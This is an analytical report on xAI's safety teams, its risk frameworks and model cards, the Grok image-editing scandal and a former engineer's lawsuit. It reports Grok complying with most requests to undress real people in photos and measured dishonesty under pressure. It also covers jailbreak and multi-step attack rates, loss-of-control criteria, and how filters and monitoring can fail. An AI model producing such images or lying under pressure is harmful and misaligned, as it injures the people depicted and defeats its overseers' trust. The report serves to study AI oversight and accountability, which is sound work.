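Musk was explaining that month's reorganisation when he wrote on 11 February 2026 that xAI's growth had "required parting ways with some people", as Observer reported. His words are sometimes read as confirming a purge, but the staff supposedly purged had announced their departures in December. Field's source might have meant that the reorganisation removed whoever was left in safety. But Pan's website still gave his job as safety at xAI in March, so unless it was out of date, at least one specialist was still there after the former employees had called safety dead.

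If the Post's number was still correct in December, Mu's departure left one or two specialists at the company when the surge in sexualised images began later that month. The head of product safety, which had more to do with such images, had also just left. The timing looks bad for xAI, although the trouble had begun months earlier, while all three men still worked there.

### Safety staff as a share of the company

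xAI grew so quickly that the same two or three people could amount to a tenth of the company or a thousandth of it, depending on which total one uses. Kim says it had around thirty employees when he joined in April 2024. By March 2025 it reportedly had about 1,200, of whom roughly 900 were AI tutors, according to Developments Today's *Another Monday Night Exit*. That would leave about 300 engineers, researchers, managers and office staff. The same article adds that xAI had laid off about 500 people by September.

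These later figures are shaky. Developments Today is a minor outlet, and it qualifies its total for March with "reportedly". Kim's lawyers write that the company grew from about thirty employees to "thousands of workers", which is hard to reconcile with 1,200 unless they were counting contractors, people who had left, or later recruits. They link the growth to the human data operation, so most of these workers were probably tutors. Kim designed the software the tutors used, so a larger workforce makes his contribution look more important. Still, in both accounts, labelling Grok's outputs took far more people than building it.

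Dividing two and three by each total gives the following shares.

| Total number of staff | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| About 30: everyone, April 2024 | 6.7% | 10% |
| About 300: everyone except tutors, March 2025 | 0.67% | 1% |
| About 700: everyone after the layoffs, if xAI hired nobody in the meantime | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| About 1,200: everyone, March 2025 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| 2,000: the lowest number that "thousands" could mean | 0.1% | 0.15% |

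The share for April 2024 is only an illustration, because the Post's count is for 2025 and the team may not have existed a year earlier. If xAI already had two or three safety specialists in April 2024, its safety hiring lagged far behind the company's growth. It would have needed 20 to 30 specialists by March 2025 to keep the same proportion among the 300 people who were not tutors.

The fairest comparison leaves out the tutors, since the safety specialists were technical staff and most tutors were not doing comparable work. On that basis, specialists made up about one in every 100 to 150 of the remaining 300 employees. Their share of engineers and researchers would be somewhat higher, because the 300 must include lawyers, recruiters and others who don't build models. Dividing by the full 1,200 would be fair only if the tutors' work on refusals also counted as safety work.

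The layoffs show that the specialists' share of the company's staff can be misleading, because it changes with the number of other employees. If xAI dismissed 500 tutors and hired nobody, the share would rise by about 70% without any additional testing of the model. Counting X's employees from the date of the merger would immediately lower the share, although the specialists would have no more models to test.

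The number of people doing this kind of work matters more than their share of the company's staff, because testing whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen takes roughly the same effort in a company of 300 as in one of 3,000. Two or three capable people, with outside contractors and enough computing time, can run a respectable set of tests on one model. They would struggle to test several models a year while also designing safeguards and investigating failures, and a team of two would lose half its capacity whenever one person was away.

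### Numbers for 2026

Neither the Post nor CNN nor Kim's lawyers gave a figure for the AI safety team after December 2025. xAI was already recruiting for the team when the Post published its count, so two or three is not a reliable estimate for 2026. In June 2026 xAI's *Trust & Safety* web page said that the company would "actively hire safety researchers", but it did not give the number it had. The human data team still had hundreds of experts that month, in subjects from finance to science, according to an internal note reported in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

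Official documents are the natural place to look for a better number. SpaceX had to describe the AI business to investors in its prospectus, and the authorities investigating Grok's images could ask who was responsible for preventing them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, X must also publish how many people moderate its content and which languages they cover. But the Post's count excludes these moderators, so even an exact figure for them would not show how many specialists were testing Grok for catastrophic risk.

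## What the safety staff handled

xAI has published far more about its safety work than about the people who did it. Since August 2025 it has issued at least seven model cards and three versions of its policy on severe risks. The two latest versions of the policy name no team, so matching the work to people means setting these documents beside job titles, court papers and the recollections of former employees.

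### Five groups

Five groups handled some part of safety at xAI or X in 2025. The table sorts their work into misuse filtering (stopping a product from helping with harmful requests), content policy and catastrophic risk.

| Group | Misuse filtering | Content policy | Catastrophic risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety team | Probably, through refusal training | Some, through work on Grok's bias | Yes, its main job | Siddiqui and colleagues; Kim's complaint |
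| Product safety | Probably its main job | Probably | Unknown | Its leader's job title |
| Model behaviour | Indirectly, through training | Tone and personality | Unknown | Its leader's job title |
| Human data team | Labelled examples for training | Applied rules | No sign of it | Former employees |
| Trust and safety at X | Removed illegal posts | Rules for posts on X | No sign of it | Former employees |

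The AI safety team seems to have worked on much besides catastrophic risk. The bias study that Kim describes is closer to content policy, and Mu, who led safety for post-training, probably dealt with ordinary refusals as well. If so, the two or three specialists spent only part of their time on pathogens and cyberweapons.

Almost everything known about xAI's product safety group comes from the title of its head, Vincent Stark. A group with that name would normally run the filters on a released product. There is no record of how many people worked for him.

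Alex Chen led the work on Grok's personality. Such work can make a chatbot safer or less safe. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the hidden instructions telling Ani, Grok's anime companion, to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be extremely jealous. They do not report who wrote the instructions.

The boundary between X and xAI was also blurred, since xAI's Safety Operations group enforced the rules for both X and Grok.

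### The first framework and the missing Grok 4 report

The AI safety team's main documents date from 2025. xAI drafted its first Risk Management Framework, a policy on testing for severe dangers and responding to them, in February and adopted it in August. The first model cards, which describe the early rounds of safety training, also appeared in August.

Grok 4 came out in July, between the draft and the final version, without a safety report. Nolan notes that xAI had published no safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either. Several of xAI's rivals had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on their major new models. xAI had not publicly joined that promise, though it did join the later one in Seoul.

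xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. If Hendrycks was right that xAI had already tested the model, the work existed before the report did, but customers and outside researchers spent those weeks with no means of checking it.

The card sorts what xAI measures into three kinds of behaviour. Abuse potential is how easily someone can get the model to help with a crime, including by using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its refusals). Concerning propensities are tendencies such as deceiving the user. Dual-use capabilities are skills with both good and bad uses, such as advanced chemistry. xAI separates them because different dangers depend on different behaviours: terrorists who want help with a chemical weapon need a model that knows science, while a model that copied itself out of the company's control would have to be good at hacking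 and at manipulating people.

Three more cards followed within three months. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the first card, states that the company tested the model before release. The company ran the abuse and propensity tests on the final version and the dual-use skills tests on a version close to final. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, rates the model a low risk for both malicious use and loss of control. It also says that the safeguards "curtail a majority of the risk", which is a modest claim because stopping 51% of the harm would satisfy it.

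For the refusal test in these cards, xAI sends the model a set of single-message requests that break its safety policy, such as a request for help making or distributing child sexual abuse material. A second model classifies each reply as help or refusal. The test takes little effort to repeat for every release, which suits a small team. It is limited because determined users rarely stop at one message and the second model can misclassify replies.

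By November, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company had trained Grok on examples of good replies to both harmless and harmful requests. It had also added input filters to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, and had used Grok to devise attacks on those filters.

The training later became more elaborate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes first training the model on examples that reason through the refusal policy, then rewarding it for good responses to a mix of harmless and harmful requests. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on harmful ones can learn to refuse too much. For example, it might refuse a nurse's question about a lethal dose, which may be worded almost the same as a poisoner's.

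Four model cards in 89 days is a respectable output for two or three people, one of whom Ba dismissed in September. The cards are also evidence against the claim that xAI did no safety work. Readers cannot tell from them how thorough the work was, and engineers outside the team may have done much of it.

### The framework of December 2025

On 30 December 2025 xAI replaced its first policy with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written to comply with a new Californian law on advanced AI. The framework covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful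 human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

For malicious use, the framework names four public tests:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, which dozens of expert virologists supplied.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to estimate dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
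- BioLP-bench gives the model a laboratory procedure containing one fatal mistake and asks it to find the mistake.
- Cybench sets 40 hacking challenges of professional difficulty.

The framework sets no pass mark for any of these tests. Its only numerical limit for malicious use applies to a private set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Before release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the questions it should refuse.

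That limit is looser than it may sound. If a model answered 5% of forbidden questions and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will usually refuse it again. But the limit applies to a fixed set of questions, and someone trying to build a weapon would vary the wording.

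For loss of control, the framework sets a limit on dishonesty. The test, called MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutrally worded question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's standard for release is a dishonesty rate below 50%. The company also lists a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but sets no limit for it.

The safeguards are more detailed for biology and chemistry than for anything else. xAI says it identified the critical steps towards a weapon with SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the government standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The steps include planning an attack, evading controls on supplies, obtaining a pathogen, and running particular experiments on it. AI filters look for conversations about those steps and return a brief refusal.

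xAI did less to prevent its models from being used in cyberattacks. Outside assessors had found the models less able than a human professional at realistic hacking, so the company relied on training them to refuse. Its general list of safeguards also mentions filters for cyberterrorism, however. Siddiqui and colleagues gave cyberweapons as their example of the AI safety team's work, but at the end of 2025 xAI had still not identified the critical steps in a cyberattack at which it could block users.

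### How many people this work needs

One engineer could run the six named tests within days once the software was set up, because computers do most of the marking. Two or three specialists could write a framework like this one with advice from outside experts, and much of its biological expertise appears to have come from outside.

The continuing duties are harder for a team of that size. xAI promises to keep testing its filters against new attacks, review the tests it uses, monitor for incidents in real time, and regularly audit whether staff follow the framework. It assigns the monitoring and audits to "risk owners", whom it does not identify. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. xAI promises automatic alerts rather than a permanent watch, so a smaller rota could cope, but someone would still have to be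 available at any hour to read the alerts.

Many of the framework's promises are also optional. xAI "may" publish test results and "may" shut down a system that threatens a catastrophe. A company could meet much of the framework with very few staff by skipping the optional parts. The framework is therefore better evidence of what xAI thought it should do than of what its employees did.

### Later frameworks and model cards

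The next version took effect on 30 June 2026 and follows a European code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI. xAI (2026) expands the two categories to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI promises to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year, and to do smaller assessments after events such as a new release or a serious incident. It also promises to release a model only if the level of risk is acceptable, which is a separate matter from who may halt a release.

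xAI's view of hacking had changed sharply in six months. In December it had relied on its models being weaker than a professional. By June it considered frontier models, connected to the right software, already able to give attackers meaningful help. It accordingly promised more testing, training against jailbreaks, filters and monitoring.

The new framework is broader but harder to check. It drops the names of the tests, the limit of one in 20 and the limit on dishonesty, and without a number an outsider can't tell whether a model passed. xAI may have good reasons for dropping them, since fixed tests go out of date and a published limit can become a target.

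xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and the company's latest known card, reports that the model falls below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. It refers readers to the framework for those thresholds, but the June framework gives none. December's limit cannot serve as the missing threshold, because it concerned how often a model answers forbidden questions, not its level of knowledge.

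With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose developers found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Answering written questions well does not make somebody competent in a laboratory, so xAI could be right that the model gives limited practical help. But xAI needs to state what score would change that conclusion.

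In other respects the card is much better than those of 2025. It covers long conversations and multi-step attacks as well as single requests, and it reports results that got worse. Standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but success on another set of attacks rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.9%. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to test its hacking ability. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and dishonesty.

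*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by LatchBio, a maker of data software for biologists, reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, whereas other companies' models relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. It credits Grok with reasoning about the purpose of a task, saying that in viral engineering, for example, Grok would help to neutralise a virus but not to redesign it.

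This result reflects well on xAI's safety training but less well on its promise of redundant layers. A separate filter is meant to catch requests that have already got past the model. xAI says that filters operate on "some deployment surfaces", so LatchBio may have used a route without them, or the model may have left them little to catch. Either way, much of the protection depended on the people who trained the model.

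Those people also had to apply a contested policy. In a post about LatchBio's results, xAI rated the risk of refusing legitimate biological work as equal to the risk of helping somebody misuse biology. It argues that doctors and public health programmes need AI to detect outbreaks early. Needless refusals do harm that work, and they happen far more often than attempts at bioterrorism. But a refusal usually causes a delay at worst, while helping with misuse could lead to an epidemic, so it is hard to see how xAI could be confident that the two risks are equal.

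Frequent releases add to the work. Grok 4.7 followed in September 2026, and Deutscher reported record scores on two safety tests, one of which, HackerBench, is xAI's own. In November Musk was planning a limited release of Grok 4.8, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). xAI now says on its website that it publishes detailed cards for each frontier model and runs safety evaluations throughout development, which commits its staff to repeating most of these tests every month or two.

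### The image-editing failure

Most of the tests described above measure what a model writes, so they could not have caught the surge of sexualised images that began after xAI added its image-editing tools to X in December 2025. Even xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the card for Grok 4.6 describe models that take in pictures but produce mainly text.

The failure happened even though xAI already had rules and filters against child abuse material. The Grok 4.1 filters screened requests to the chatbot, but an editing request can look innocent. The words "put her in a bikini" don't show that the person in the photograph is 12, or that she never agreed to the edit. A filter also has to examine the picture, and preferably the result.

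X's own filters ran later and could detect only images already in a database of known abuse. They matched images by digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a picture's contents. A well-designed fingerprint still matches after the picture is resized or its colours change slightly.

If somebody uses an AI tool to sexualise an ordinary school photograph, the database has no fingerprint for either picture, because the original is legal and the edited version is new. X could add the edited version's fingerprint once somebody had reported and confirmed it, but the next edit would produce another unknown picture.

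Software that classifies pictures by their content, instead of matching them against known images, can catch new ones, but it makes more mistakes because it has to estimate whether a person is real, undressed or under age. The surest place to stop the abuse is therefore the generator, which belonged to xAI and can block a request before the image exists.

Moderators at X could not have covered all of Grok, because a picture made in the app might never appear on X. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Grok's phone app, website and X account for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 22 January. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and criticised poor age checks and failing moderation.

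xAI did some child-safety work during these weeks. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, wrote that the company made more than 135,000 such reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 in the first 16 weeks of 2026. The daily average rose from about 370 to more than 1,100. More abuse, better detection or both could explain the increase.

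The centre had complained in late 2025 that xAI's reports lacked details useful to the police. By 10 January, at the height of the image scandal, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users and rebuilt its reporting software. Fernández presents this as prompt cooperation, and xAI does seem to have fixed the problem quickly, but its original reports on those users had lacked some of the information investigators wanted. He does not say which team did the work.

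### What the labellers were told

For months, the human data team had expected to handle sexual material. In spring 2025, shortly before Musk left his government post, xAI asked the team's members to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual, violent and other disturbing content. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it, which makes the waiver some of the firmest evidence in their account. The human resources department then sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

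Former employees recalled that by summer xAI had also dropped its early advice to skip sexual content, and that a worker on the image generator could label AI-made nudes. Another employee said colleagues regularly trained Grok's audio recognition on explicit conversations, which sometimes included sexual violence.

A company needs labelled examples of nudity to build a filter that detects it, so labelling nudes isn't necessarily a sign of laxity. The purpose of the labels matters. A former manager told Siddiqui and colleagues that the team was training Grok to take part in sexual conversations. The image worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, which suggests that the labels had not yet produced an effective block.

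The labellers could see what users asked for and how Grok responded, but they had little control over those responses. Their job was to apply instructions, and there is no sign that they could change the generator's rules.

### Whose job was it?

X's safety staff noticed the danger too. They found it difficult to work out which xAI team to contact, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. Neither is quoted on the reason, but it was probably the way xAI divided the work. Product safety was responsible for filters, the AI safety team for major harms, model behaviour for how Grok responded, the human data team for labels, and the Imagine team for the image generator. Each could reasonably have passed a complaint to another. X and xAI had also merged only in March, and xAI had few safety staff, whose number was about to fall.

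The product safety group's name suggests that it should have dealt with the illegal edits. They were a defect in a released tool, and product safety was the group most likely to be responsible for such a tool's filters. The AI safety team was less likely to be responsible, because its job was to prevent harms on the scale of cyberattacks. X's moderators were responsible for the pictures once they appeared on the network, but not for the tool that made them.

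But Stark had announced his departure in early December, the same month xAI released the editing tools to everyone on X. No public record shows who took over his duties, or whether he had approved the plan before he left. The group responsible may have had no leader for several weeks.

xAI's December framework set thresholds for weapons and dishonesty but none for sexual images. In it, xAI cited Grok's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff could watch its replies there and respond quickly to problems. When xAI published that claim on 30 December, users on X were openly asking Grok to undress women. The monitoring was aimed at the dangers the framework covered, so the staff doing it may not have thought they were responsible for acting on these images.

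But confusion about remit does not fully explain the failure. Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Those managers could have found the right team at xAI even if a moderator could not. If Musk was as unhappy about restrictions on the image generator as CNN's source said, the weak limits were at least partly a leadership decision, and a clearer division of work would not have changed them.

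## Where safety staff sat and whether they could stop a release

The people who worked on safety at xAI could test a model, train it to refuse, write a report or complain to a manager. Musk could block a release, but no public document or former employee's account shows that any of them could. A former engineer's lawsuit gives the fullest account of an argument over safety inside the company. In that account, only one objection clearly succeeds, and it does so because Musk steps in.

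### Who answered to whom

xAI began with a very short chain of command. Devin Kim, the engineer who brought the lawsuit, says he reported directly to Musk when he joined in April 2024. His promotion that December put a layer between them, and from then on he answered to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. By Kim's account, Ba dismissed him in September 2025, two months after he had moved to the AI safety team full-time. That suggests the team sat under Ba, or at least that Kim's job did.

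Norman Mu, who led safety work in post-training, probably answered to Ba as well, since post-training is part of research. It is unclear who supervised Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, or Alex Chen, who ran the work on Grok's personality. Dan Hendrycks, as an outside adviser, could argue with Ba but had no authority over him.

X had its own managers. Linda Yaccarino, its chief executive, stepped down in July 2025, and Musk divided her responsibilities among three executives instead of replacing her. Wayt reported in *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI* that the teams at X and xAI still worked largely apart, although the companies had merged in March. A moderator at X who was worried about Grok therefore had to rely on someone near the top, where Musk was in charge of both organisations, to pass the complaint to xAI.

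Siddiqui and colleagues describe Musk as a constant presence at xAI's offices after he left his government post in May 2025. He sometimes slept there, and he repeatedly promoted a new measure of success in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Wayt links his closer involvement to frequent reorganisations, demotions and firings. Musk was within reach of safety staff, but he was pressing for more use of Grok, and a manager who heard a warning might be gone a month later.

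### Whether Jimmy Ba led safety

When Ba resigned in February 2026, The Daily Beast called him "research and safety lead", and Nolan and Observer described him similarly. The three articles came out at about the same time, so they may all rely on one source. Babu and Hu, who covered his departure for Reuters, called him only a co-founder.

If Kim's account is right, Ba was in charge of safety in the sense that he supervised a member of the safety team, received the team's findings and could fire its staff. But Kim also calls him a vocal opponent of safety. If that is true too, the title "safety lead" could mislead readers into thinking that xAI lost its main advocate of caution when he resigned.

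Even if Kim is unfair to Ba, the two jobs are hard to combine. A head of research wants the next model to be good and to come out soon, while a head of safety sometimes has to say that it isn't ready. When one person does both, nobody else learns how he resolved that conflict.

### The chart of February 2026

Musk announced a new structure at a staff meeting on 11 February, the day after Ba resigned, and xAI posted the recording on X. Babu and Hu list four areas and the person in charge of each:

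- Grok's main model and voice product, under Aman Madaan.
- Coding models and the infrastructure for machine learning, under Manuel Kroiss.
- Imagine, the image and video generator, under Guodong Zhang, another co-founder.
- Macrohard, a project to automate the work of whole companies, under Toby Pohlen.

Field pointed out that the chart Musk shared did not mention a safety team. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because xAI presumably still had lawyers and accountants, who did not have one of the four areas either. Alexander Pan was apparently still working on safety at xAI in March. Any remaining safety specialists probably worked inside one of the four areas, most likely Madaan's, or directly for Musk.

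If the safety staff worked in Madaan's area, they would have answered to the person whose model they were testing. They would also have had no authority over Zhang's image generator, which had caused a worldwide scandal a month earlier. Reporting directly to Musk would have given them more influence, but no former employee has described that arrangement.

Musk's own explanation was about the company's size and speed. He told the staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones.

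On 12 March Zhang announced that he had left, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). In June Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, took over the human data team from Diego Pasini, whom Bloomberg described as a "college-aged engineer". xAI does not seem to have announced a successor to Ba on safety.

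### Group chats and direct changes

The former employee who told Field that safety was a "dead org" also said that xAI made a lot of its decisions about what to ship in a group chat on X that included Musk and the whole company. Field's other source said engineers put unreviewed changes straight into the live product.

Deciding in a group chat is less reckless than it may sound, because a junior engineer who found a fault could tell Musk and everyone else at once, without going through Ba. At a company with an approval committee, the same warning might take a week to reach anyone who could act on it.

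A group chat has no list of people who must agree before a release. If the one person who tests for biological risks is on a plane, the decision can go ahead, and colleagues may take silence for consent. Objecting also means contradicting the owner in front of the entire staff. The "dead org" source said that leaders disagreed over which features to prioritise and that infighting sometimes stalled progress, but Field reports no case in which safety was the reason for a dispute or delay.

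Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a son with Musk, gives a similar account of how he worked. She told Siddiqui and colleagues that he often showed her messages in which he told xAI engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for bold and unapologetic. She was in a custody dispute with him and Grok had produced degrading images of her, so she is not a neutral witness.

Grok's early record fits the claim that xAI found faults after release rather than before. In February 2025, around the launch of Grok 3, users shared screenshots in which the chatbot said that Musk and Donald Trump both deserved the death penalty. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, then the chief engineer, called it a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that the company had patched it. The main argument for letting engineers change the live product directly is that they can repair it quickly. xAI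 can correct an offensive reply the same day, but a later fix does little about a recipe or picture that users have already saved.

### Kim's complaints

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. His account consists of allegations in the complaint his lawyers filed, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026).

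Before xAI, Kim worked at the data company Scale AI, where he led a project that produced training data to help OpenAI's systems detect violent and pornographic material. At xAI he built Starfleet Academy, the software in which tutors label Grok's outputs. After his promotion to lead research tools in December 2024, he led the creation of Nebula, which researchers used to inspect how models behaved. This work gave him an unusually wide view of how xAI evaluated its models, although he was a full-time safety employee for only about the last two months.

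He says he began to complain in December 2024, when he told Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few resources and too little support. xAI had just released an image generation model. In January 2025 he warned them that Grok could give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed that xAI run tougher tests of biological risk and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He discussed this with Keiran Paster, who led one of the research teams.

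According to Kim, Ba was scornful. Kim alleges that Ba said in autumn 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. When Kim suggested that Grok might help somebody develop anthrax, Ba allegedly indicated that this was not a concern. These remarks may as easily have been gallows humour as policy, and a complaint doesn't convey tone. Kim is suing the two companies and not Ba, so Ba does not have to file a reply.

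Kim had more success with his study of Grok's political and racial bias. Paster approved it in June 2025, and Kim says he needed that support because the topic was sensitive at xAI. The company blamed bad code for the "MechaHitler" posts in July. Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had written to counter a suspected bias in the model, and he says the company should have fixed the training instead. In August he sent the legal department a report on discrimination, and Ba received a copy. He also presented his findings to the head of legal, Lily Lim, and later to Musk.

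### The tests for Grok Code 1

The complaint devotes three sentences to its most direct allegation about who could stop a release. Kim alleges that in or around August 2025, Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid safety testing that European law required. According to the complaint, Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

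Kim does not say what Ba misrepresented, who told Musk, or what Musk then did. The timing is at least plausible, because the EU's AI Act began to apply to new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The Act requires the makers of the most capable ones to test them for severe risks. A developer could try to avoid that duty by understating the computing power used in training, or by presenting a coding model as too specialised to count as general-purpose.

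The model is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI says it tested before release. That is consistent with Musk having insisted on the tests, but also with nobody ever having tried to skip them.

If Kim is right, a safety objection prevailed over the wishes of the co-founder in charge of research because of Musk. This is the best evidence for Musk's claim that a company can take safety seriously without a safety department. But the arrangement was fragile, because the tests depended on somebody getting his attention in time.

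### The dismissal

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Musk on the bias study. Kim says Musk doubted that Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric (a set of marking criteria) and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work during or around the following week, when Kim was also due to present it to the company's leaders.

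On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room and fired him, although Hendrycks had objected by phone. Kim says that Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night, without success. Kim then wrote to Musk asking for his job back so he could continue the safety work. Musk did not reply.

The sequence looks suspicious, but retaliation for safety complaints is not the only possible explanation. Ba already had the written report and Musk had just heard about the project, so firing Kim could not have kept the findings secret. If Ba knew what Musk had said about him on Friday, he may have had a more personal motive. Kim's own lawyers also allege that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

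The opening lines of Kim's public farewell gave no hint of a dispute. "September was my last month at xAI!" he wrote on 3 October, before praising the tools his team had built, as quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*. An engineer looking for his next job has good reason to sound cheerful, so the post is weak evidence against his claims. For the same reason, the friendly farewells of xAI's other safety staff are weak evidence that they left on good terms.

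### What a verdict would settle

Kim brings two claims of retaliation under California's labour code and one each of wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of good faith. He wants damages and a jury trial. To win on the main retaliation claim, he must show that he had good reason to believe he was reporting a breach of the law, and that his reports contributed to his dismissal. He does not have to prove that Grok was dangerous. If he shows both, xAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

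Kim's case is difficult because neglecting safety is often legal. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites a federal law against giving weapons instructions to someone the supplier knows intends to commit violence, but a chatbot's maker rarely knows what its users intend. A jury could believe everything Kim says about Ba and still find against him. It could also find for him without deciding whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

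The lawyers write that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored his directives. Kim may simply be describing what he saw, but this favorable account of Musk also helps Kim's case, since it presents Kim as an employee who upheld the owner's wishes rather than one who got in the way. However, the lawyers also connect the "MechaHitler" instructions with Musk's goal of a model that rejected whatever he considered "woke".

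Field's "zero safety" source described Musk very differently, saying that Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted serious tests for weapons risks but few limits on politics or sex. His public statements fit that reading fairly well.

Since the dismissal, Kim has become president of the Center for AI Safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Hendrycks directs the same nonprofit, so Kim's most important known witness is now his colleague. xAI's lawyers will probably point that out. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment, and no news outlet seems to have reported a formal answer from the companies, a ruling or a settlement since then.

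### Who may stop a model under xAI's own rules

Under xAI's December 2025 framework, the same unnamed "risk owners" are responsible for reducing the risks assigned to them and for auditing whether staff follow the framework. An owner who skipped a test would therefore be responsible for catching their own omission. xAI does not give the owners' rank or say that they can refuse a release.

xAI says it may temporarily shut down a running system if it determines that leaving the system on would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. That is a high threshold, and the company doesn't say who decides whether it has been met. In an emergency, an engineer on duty needs to know whether she may switch Grok off herself or needs someone else's approval first.

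The release rules are even looser. Before a release, xAI reviews test results and how well the safeguards work, but it reserves the right to "balance various factors" and accepts that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk identified by one of its tests. It gives the reasonable example of a model that is dangerous in the hands of hackers but might do more good than harm if only trusted defenders could use it. But the general wording would also let managers release a model that had failed to meet one of the framework's limits, if they judged the benefits large enough.

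Employees may report breaches of the framework anonymously, and xAI promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says they have whistleblower protections if they tell government agencies about an imminent threat to the public. These provisions might have helped Kim, though he had made most of his complaints openly.

Safety Operations, the group that enforces the rules on X and Grok, has narrower powers. Its analysts act against users and content, and xAI expects its manager's team to escalate cases "as needed". SpaceXSI later advertised for a *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* who can recognise when a case should go to the company's lawyers or to the national clearing house for child abuse reports. An analyst can therefore remove a picture and report the user who asked for it, but the advertised duties do not include switching off the feature that made it.

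### What regulators and governments ask

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about who is responsible for what. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, in summer 2025. The chapter covers four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing how the company handles them, managing them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the arrangement works.

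A company can meet this part of the chapter by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership to executives such as the head of research. It must then give monitoring to another executive who does not run research or product development. If Ba was the only executive responsible for both research and safety, xAI did not have that separation in 2025. Its June 2026 framework follows the code but names no team, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI has it now.

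The chapter also requires enough staff, money, computing power and access to information for this work. It sets no minimum number of staff, so whether two or three specialists are enough depends on what else the company provides. The company itself judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, and if they are not, it has to reduce them before going ahead. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which makes it one of the few bodies outside SpaceX that could overrule Musk on a release.

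California law protects staff who report safety concerns but gives them no power to stop a release. The state's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Kim lost his job too early to use this law and relies mainly on the state's older, general rules.

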